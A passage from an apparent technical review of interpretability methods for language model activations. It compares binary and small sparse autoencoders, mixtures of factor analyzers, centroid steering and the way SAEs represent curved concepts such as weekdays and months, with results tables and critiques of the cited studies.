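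They also trained a version called GroupMax, which divides the elements into $k$ groups and activates the largest in each. This is an additive code with $k$ separate codebooks. The table gives scores for classifying text from a few elements, using four layers of the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2 with $k = 32$:

| Layer | With amplitudes | On-off, TopK | On-off, GroupMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.5 |
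| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 67.6 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 68.7 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 76.8 |

Restricting each group to one element did not lower scores on this test. GroupMax also used a different method to estimate gradients, so the grouping may not be why it scored slightly higher.

The on-off elements looked even better in SmolLM2-1.7B. Their average F1 score on an automated interpretability test was 0.88, compared with 0.78 for elements with amplitudes. Weighting each element by how often it fired lowered these averages to 0.80 and 0.66. In the smaller model, the same weighting had put the elements with amplitudes slightly ahead, so how much very frequent elements lower the score may depend on the model. However, the 1.7B result comes from a single training run.

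An element can also score highly despite gaps in what it detects. One on-off element with a perfect score fired on words such as "searching", "looking" and "quest", but missed some uses of "search" in the same passages. The test compared the element's examples with random text, which rarely contains such words.

Quirke and colleagues do not recommend on-off elements for most purposes. They suggest dictionaries that mix on-off and graded elements, since only some properties come in degrees.

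Very frequent elements may be avoidable. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) don't fix $k$. They add a training penalty, computed over whole batches of activations, for elements that fire often or tend to fire together. They report no very frequent elements, and more interpretable elements than in the SAEs they compared. Rounding to 0 or 1 still loses information. To recover some of it, they combine several on-off elements into one continuous value, which effectively brings amplitudes back.

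### Sparse autoencoders with 5 to 50 elements

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* uses small SAEs to cluster the steps in a model's written reasoning, such as restating the question or doing a calculation. The researchers averaged the activations over each of 430,122 sentences and trained TopK SAEs on these averages, with 5 to 50 elements and $k = 3$. The SAEs have far fewer elements than the activations have dimensions, since even one of the smaller models has $d = 1{,}536$.

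There are 455 ways to choose three active elements from 15, but in their main experiment the researchers kept only the strongest element at each position, which turns the SAE's output into a one-hot label. They used the labels to decide how to steer a base model towards the behaviour of a version trained to reason at length. On two pairs of models, this closed about 77% of the gap in accuracy on mathematics problems, compared with 20–28% when they picked the label at random. A single label therefore carried useful information about what kind of step should come next.

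The labels were also fairly easy to recognise. For one SAE with 15 elements, a person labelled each category from example sentences without seeing the language model's labels. Eight of the person's labels matched the model's fully, six partly, and one not at all.

The evidence that the categories are stable is weaker than it looks. When the researchers trained the same SAE five times, 93% of the elements in one run matched an element in another, compared with about 30% for large SAEs. Two elements counted as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.7, but different elements of the same SAE usually had cosine similarities close to 1, so two elements could match without representing the same kind of step.

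*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* doesn't compare these SAEs with k-means, which would be the natural baseline for a method that ends up with one label per position. The researchers expect other clustering methods would probably work about as well, because their argument depends on having categories of reasoning steps, not on how those categories were found.

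## Clusters with directions of variation inside them

Instead of adding more codes, one can keep a single region per activation and add a few numbers that give the activation's position within the region. Budd and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of regions, this is the most accurate choice among autoencoders that apply one linear map and one offset throughout each region. K-means and TopK SAEs both belong to this class. The optimal autoencoder reconstructs an activation in region $i$ as

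$$\hat{x} = \bar{x}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{K_i} \big(u_{ij} \cdot (x - \bar{x}_i)\big)\, u_{ij},$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean of the region's activations and $u_{i1}, u_{i2}, \dots$ are the region's own principal components. If every number in the code costs a penalty $\lambda$, a component is worth keeping only when the variance along it exceeds $\lambda$. A region whose members differ in many ways therefore gets more components than a simple one.

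Suppose one cluster contains $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(4,0)$, and another contains $(10,0)$, $(10,2)$ and $(10,4)$. K-means leaves a total squared error of 16. Adding one local direction to each cluster, horizontal in the first and vertical in the second, removes all of this error. The variance along each direction is $8/3$, so the optimal autoencoder keeps both directions at $\lambda = 1$ and drops both at $\lambda = 3$.

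The drawback is that the coordinates in different regions share no meaning. A coordinate of 2 means "right of centre" in the first cluster and "above centre" in the second. If French text shifted every activation in the same direction, this autoencoder would have to learn that direction separately in each region, and nothing in the code would show that the copies were the same. An SAE avoids this by using the same directions everywhere, but loses some accuracy. On Budd and colleagues' 100 points, k-means with one local direction per cluster had a lower error than the SAE.

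The proof compares autoencoders with the same regions, so it doesn't show that clustering with local directions beats SAEs in practice. An SAE with thousands of elements has far more regions than anyone could store separately.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

Shafran and colleagues applied this idea to language models with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It assumes that each activation comes from one of $N$ regions, and that an activation from region $i$ has the form

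$$x = \mu_i + W_i z + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the region's centroid and the $R$ columns of $W_i$ are its local directions. The $R$ coordinates in $z$ follow a standard normal distribution, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that is independent in each dimension. Each region is therefore a Gaussian cloud stretched along its local directions. Rotating the columns of $W_i$ among themselves gives the same cloud, so individual columns need not be meaningful even though the subspace they span is.

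Assignment is soft. If $\pi_i$ is the share of activations that come from region $i$ and $p(x \mid i)$ is the density of its cloud at $x$, the region's weight is

$$r_i(x) = \frac{\pi_i\, p(x \mid i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, p(x \mid j)} .$$

A point's weights depend on each region's shape as well as its distance. For example, two equally common regions in the plane might have a noise variance of 1 in each coordinate, the first with centroid $(0,0)$ and local direction $(3,0)$, and the second with centroid $(5,0)$ and local direction $(0,3)$. K-means would assign the point $(3,0)$ to the second region because that centroid is nearer. But the point lies on the first region's long axis, and it is two standard deviations from the second centroid along that region's short axis, so the first region gets 82% of the weight. The first region's estimate of the point is $(2.7, 0)$, because the model treats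 part of the offset as noise, and the second region's is $(5,0)$. Their weighted average is $(3.1, 0)$. In practice, an MFA usually puts most of a point's weight on a single region.

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 10 local directions per region. They set the initial centroids by running k-means on 4 million activations, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to maximize the likelihood of 100 million activations. Using randomly chosen activations as the initial centroids took less computation but led to a worse fit.

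Local directions reduce the number of regions needed. In the earlier example of 20 independent on-off features, an exact one-hot dictionary needs 1,048,576 centroids. With 10 local directions per region, 1,024 regions are enough, because the regions can distinguish the patterns of 10 features and the directions can represent the other 10. But with hundreds of features, the number of regions would again be unmanageable.

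### "National" and film genres

One region in Llama-3.1-8B contains uses of the word "National". To see what it represents, Shafran and colleagues changed activations and looked at which next tokens became more likely. Moving an activation towards the centroid promoted words that often follow "National", such as "Association", "Institute" and "Museum". Adding single local directions promoted narrower groups:

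| Region | Centroid | Three local directions |
|---|---|---|
| "National" | Association, Institute, Museum | Register, historic / League, hockey / Committee, Congress |
| Film genres | thriller, horror, sitcom | fantasy, RPG / television, series / detective, spy |

K-means would give all these uses of "National" one label or, with more clusters, split them into unrelated labels. The MFA keeps them together and still records how they differ. But its "League, hockey" direction belongs only to this region, so a sports direction in another region would be a separate object.

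Shafran and colleagues call regions such as "National" narrow and regions such as film genres broad. In a sample of regions and directions labelled by a language model, variation inside narrow regions was more often a matter of form, such as punctuation or capitals, while broad regions varied more in meaning. The local directions became more semantic as the number of regions increased. The direction labels are somewhat subjective, since the human annotators agreed with each other only weakly (Cohen's kappa of 0.29).

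Some concepts cover several regions. For example, neighbouring regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings formed a broader theme of emotions. A language model compared 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs with their three nearest neighbours to measure how common this is. At least one neighbour shared the region's theme in 61% of cases, at least two in 36%, and all three in 20%. In the other 39% of cases, none of the three neighbours shared the theme, so distance between centroids is an unreliable guide to which regions belong together. Randomly chosen regions would have been a useful baseline, because broad themes can match by chance.

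### Accuracy and readability against sparse autoencoders

The local directions make reconstruction much better than with k-means. Shafran and colleagues measured the mean squared error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia:

| Model and layer | SAE | K-means, 32,000 regions | MFA, 1,000 regions | MFA, 32,000 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.104 | 1.098 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.966 | 5.430 | 4.477 |
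| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.045 |

An MFA with 1,000 regions does at least as well as k-means with 32,000 clusters. Adding ten coordinates to each region therefore helps at least as much as using 32 times more clusters, as one would expect if activations vary continuously inside each cluster.

Shafran and colleagues write that the SAEs have lower error in every setting, but in these figures the largest MFA has lower error than the SAE in two of the four. In layer 8 of Llama, even plain k-means has less than a quarter of the SAE's error. This is so unlike the other layers that the SAE probably has a problem specific to that layer, for example with a few extremely large activations. The comparison also isn't matched for size. On Gemma, the largest MFA stores about 811 million numbers and the SAE about 300 million.

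An MFA can have a large error on an activation far from all the training data, because it can only describe the activation with an existing region and that region's 10 directions. An SAE might describe it better with a new combination of its elements.

Shafran and colleagues also compared how much of each method's description of an activation a person could understand. They decomposed 50 activations with each method and calculated the share that came from interpretable parts, weighting each part by its length. This share averaged 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs.

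This gap is hard to interpret because the two methods were judged differently. For an SAE element, a language model decided whether an existing description from Neuronpedia was relevant to the token and its context, so an element could fail because its description was poor. For the position inside an MFA region, graduate students compared the activation's nearest neighbours in the region with the members farthest from it. They counted the position as interpretable if the neighbours shared a concept that the farthest members lacked or showed much more weakly. This contrast makes a shared concept easier to find, as random decoys did in Motio's test of clusters.

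The weighting also favours MFAs. An MFA description has only two parts, the centroid and the offset from it. If the centroid is three times as long as the offset, a readable centroid alone gives a score of 0.75. Every centroid also includes any constant vector that all activations share, which makes the centroid longer but no more informative.

### What the centroids hold

In the most informative experiment, Shafran and colleagues removed the local directions and tested what the centroids can do alone. They used two tasks from MIB, a benchmark for finding where a model stores a particular variable. The first, RAVEL, is used here to edit a place's continent, language or country. The second uses multiple-choice questions, where the variable is a pointer to the position of the correct answer.

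In both tasks, the researcher copies part of the activation's description from one prompt to another and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. A learned mask decides which parts to copy. This masking method, DBM, can also work directly on the coordinates of the activation. DAS, the strongest supervised method, learns its own directions for each variable. The table gives accuracy on Gemma-2-2B, in per cent:

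| Variable | SAE | PCA | DBM | DAS | Full MFA | MFA centroids only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 84.2 | 85.7 | 86 |
| Language | 58.9 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 | 64.0 | 64 |
| Country | 56.1 | 53.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 60.0 | 59 |
| Answer position | 64.9 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 39 |

Centroids alone do as well as the full MFA on the three geographical variables, but on the answer's position they reach only 39% accuracy, compared with 80% for the full MFA. The full MFA's accuracy on position was between 36% and 47% in every layer before layer 17, where it jumped to 80%. So the centroids carry roughly as little usable information about the answer's position as the activations do before the pointer forms.

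This fits the rule that clustering separates strong features first. Places on different continents may differ enough to fall into different regions. The correct answer to any question can be in any position, so if the question's subject affects the activation more than the answer's position does, each region will contain questions with every answer position. The position then varies only within regions, and a one-hot label loses it.

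The geographical variables may not be stored only as regions, though. A single factor analyzer, which has one centroid and one set of directions for all activations, matched the MFA on RAVEL, so a few global directions can work as well as the centroids. Global directions can also find the pointer in the multiple-choice task. Shafran and colleagues conclude that the directions must be local because the single factor analyzer reached only 35%, but PCA, which also uses one set of directions everywhere, scored 77.9% on Gemma and beat the MFA on Llama, 74.3% to 70.5%. PCA presumably uses a much larger set of directions, so local directions may be a more compact way to find the pointer.

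The layer-by-layer scores are another reason to be cautious about the geographical results. On Llama, the MFA's scores for continent, language and country stay at about 82%, 67% and 63% from layer 17 to the last layer, while the SAE's fall to about 63%, 56% and 51%. In the last layer, changing one token's activation can no longer affect predictions at later tokens. The MFA's flat scores might therefore be the same as the model would get without any edit, in which case centroids alone would trivially match them. Scoring the unedited model under the same conditions would settle this.

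These MFAs also differ from the large ones described above. Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's own training prompts, with only 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for the multiple-choice task. The SAEs were trained on general text. On Llama, the MFAs beat the SAEs on all four variables by 5 to 11 points, but part of that lead could come from the difference in training data. Rumbelow's 203 general-purpose regions did badly on RAVEL, which also suggests that fitting regions to the task helps.

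### Steering towards a region

Centroids are also useful for steering what a model writes. Shafran and colleagues replaced an activation $x$ with

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_i ,$$

which moves it part of the way to a centroid. They had the model continue the words "I think that" and asked a language model to rate how well the text matched the region's description and how fluent it was. They tried 15 strengths for each of 250 regions or SAE elements per layer and kept the best result.

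On Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for SAE elements, and on Llama it was about a third higher, although layer 8 was an exception. The centroids matched the intended concept better, but the text was slightly less fluent. The centroids also did better than difference in means, but worse than prompting and ReFT-r1, which learns a steering direction from labelled examples.

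The absolute scores were low. On a separate sample from layer 18 of Gemma, centroids averaged 0.24 and SAE elements 0.195 on a scale from 0 to 2. Adding the centroid to the activation instead of moving towards it halved the centroids' score to 0.124, so centroids work better as targets than as directions to add. Since this steering test didn't use the local directions, plain k-means centroids might do equally well.

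An independent test does use them. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, studied six concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. For each concept they chose the best-matching MFA region, drew random points from its cloud and moved activations towards those points. A good result had to mention the concept, stay fluent, follow the instruction and cover many different members. On the small model Gemma-3-1B, the combined scores, again out of 2, were:

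| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means between members (supervised) | 1.59 |
| MFA | 1.40 |
| Random directions around the concept's mean | 1.39 |
| SAE | 0.99 |
| Prompting | 0.98 |

The MFA clearly beat the SAE, but it did no better than random directions around the right centre. On this model, the centre therefore mattered at least as much as the directions in which activations vary around it. On the other three models, random directions did much worse, so the directions mattered more. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because Appapogu and colleagues drew its points around the origin, and the other methods also scored lower when their points were drawn that way.

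The MFA's results varied widely between models. For days of the week, it scored 1.55 on Qwen-3.5-4B against the SAE's 0.54, but on Llama-3.1-8B it scored 0.32 against 1.40. Perhaps no single region covered the days well on Llama. On the larger models, prompting was again the best method overall.

### Concepts on a curve

Days of the week are a good test of what regions and directions can each represent, because language models arrange them in a circle. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, so two perpendicular directions with positive or negative weights describe every point on it exactly. (An SAE needs four elements, because its weights can't be negative, but only two are active at a time.) If the circle has a radius of 1, the options compare as follows:

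| Description | Vectors stored | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Seven centroids | 7 | 0.44 |
| Seven centroids with one local direction each | 14 | 0.07 |
| Two directions shared by all points | 2 | 0 |

The local directions help because a short piece of a circle is nearly straight. Shared directions are still better here, but they don't show where on the plane real activations lie. They can describe the centre of the circle as easily as any day, even though the centre doesn't represent a day.

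Curvature matters for steering because a straight line between two points can leave the curve. On a circle of radius 1 with seven evenly spaced days, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday is only 0.22 from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 from every day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering along the curve through the centroids with steering in a straight line, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?". Following the curve shifted the model's answer steadily from one day to the next, while the straight line made it jump between days that aren't adjacent.

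SAEs seem to use more elements for such curves than they need. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes:

- **Capture** means that the same small group of elements describes every value of the concept.
- **Shattering** means that different values activate different elements, much as in k-means.
- **Dilution** means that many overlapping elements are active, and no small group is enough.

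They trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B and reconstructed concepts such as days, colours and years from a growing number of elements. Accuracy levelled off only when they used many more elements than the number of dimensions the concept occupied. They classify this pattern as dilution. Individual elements responded to limited parts of each concept's curve.

The elements for years show that the SAE does more than cluster. Some fired for a particular last digit, and others for a particular decade. With ten elements of each kind, an SAE could distinguish all hundred years of a century, while a one-hot dictionary would need a hundred elements.

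The number of active elements, $k$, affects which outcome occurs. On artificial data made from 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions, Bhalla and colleagues found that capture was best at about $k = 4$ and got worse at lower and higher values. Even at those values, they could often recover the shapes by grouping elements by which ones fired together or excluded each other. Grouping elements by similarity of direction worked poorly, because elements for opposite parts of a curve can point in very different directions.

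A mathematical result explains why one active element is the hardest case. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that if a concept fills $D$ dimensions and only $k < D$ elements may describe it, the number of elements needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows at least as fast as

$$\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k} .$$

For a circle and $k = 1$, the exponent is 1, so ten times the precision requires ten times as many elements. With one non-negative amplitude, an error of at most 0.1 requires 32 evenly spaced elements, and an error of at most 0.01 requires 315. For a concept that fills six dimensions, the exponent at $k = 1$ is 5. Once $k$ reaches $D$, $D$ directions are enough. An ordinary SAE with 50 active elements can easily use two of them for a circle, so the result doesn't imply that it must split the circle.

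Training may still favour splitting one feature across many elements. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with a sparsity penalty on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the SAEs grew to dozens of elements. In a worst-case simulation, one common curved concept took up so many of an SAE's 100 million elements that the SAE found only 3 million features. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, as they would if a feature varied in strength, the SAEs used only about two elements per dimension. They also found few near-duplicate elements in SAEs trained on Gemma, and they leave open whether real SAEs waste much of their capacity this way.

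Another fix is to make each element a small group of directions and still add several elements together. Unlike an MFA's local directions, a group's directions are the same for every input, so its coordinates keep their meaning. *Structuring Sparsity* does this for image models, and subspace-aware SAEs do it for language models. The subspace-aware SAE on GPT-2 had 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active at a time, so it had as many active coordinates as an ordinary SAE with $k = 120$.

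 *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) describes the underlying assumption as a sum of points, each drawn from one of a few low-dimensional shapes.

The groups kept related values together. In Mistral-7B, the largest contributions to the representation of months came from 12 elements of an ordinary SAE but from only two groups, and the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring inside one of those groups. On GPT-2, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that a classifier could tell which member of a family was present, such as which weekday, 86.2% of the time with one group and 68.9% of the time with up to six elements of the best ordinary SAE. The groups recovered slightly less of the model's next-token loss, 98.7% compared with 99.6–99.7%. They also scored lower on automated interpretability, perhaps because a group that covers several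 related values is harder to describe in one sentence.

Groups of directions don't fully prevent splitting either. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea, 2026) found that the method from *Structuring Sparsity* still splits some curves across several groups. It proposes groups of varying size and a different rule for choosing which groups are active.
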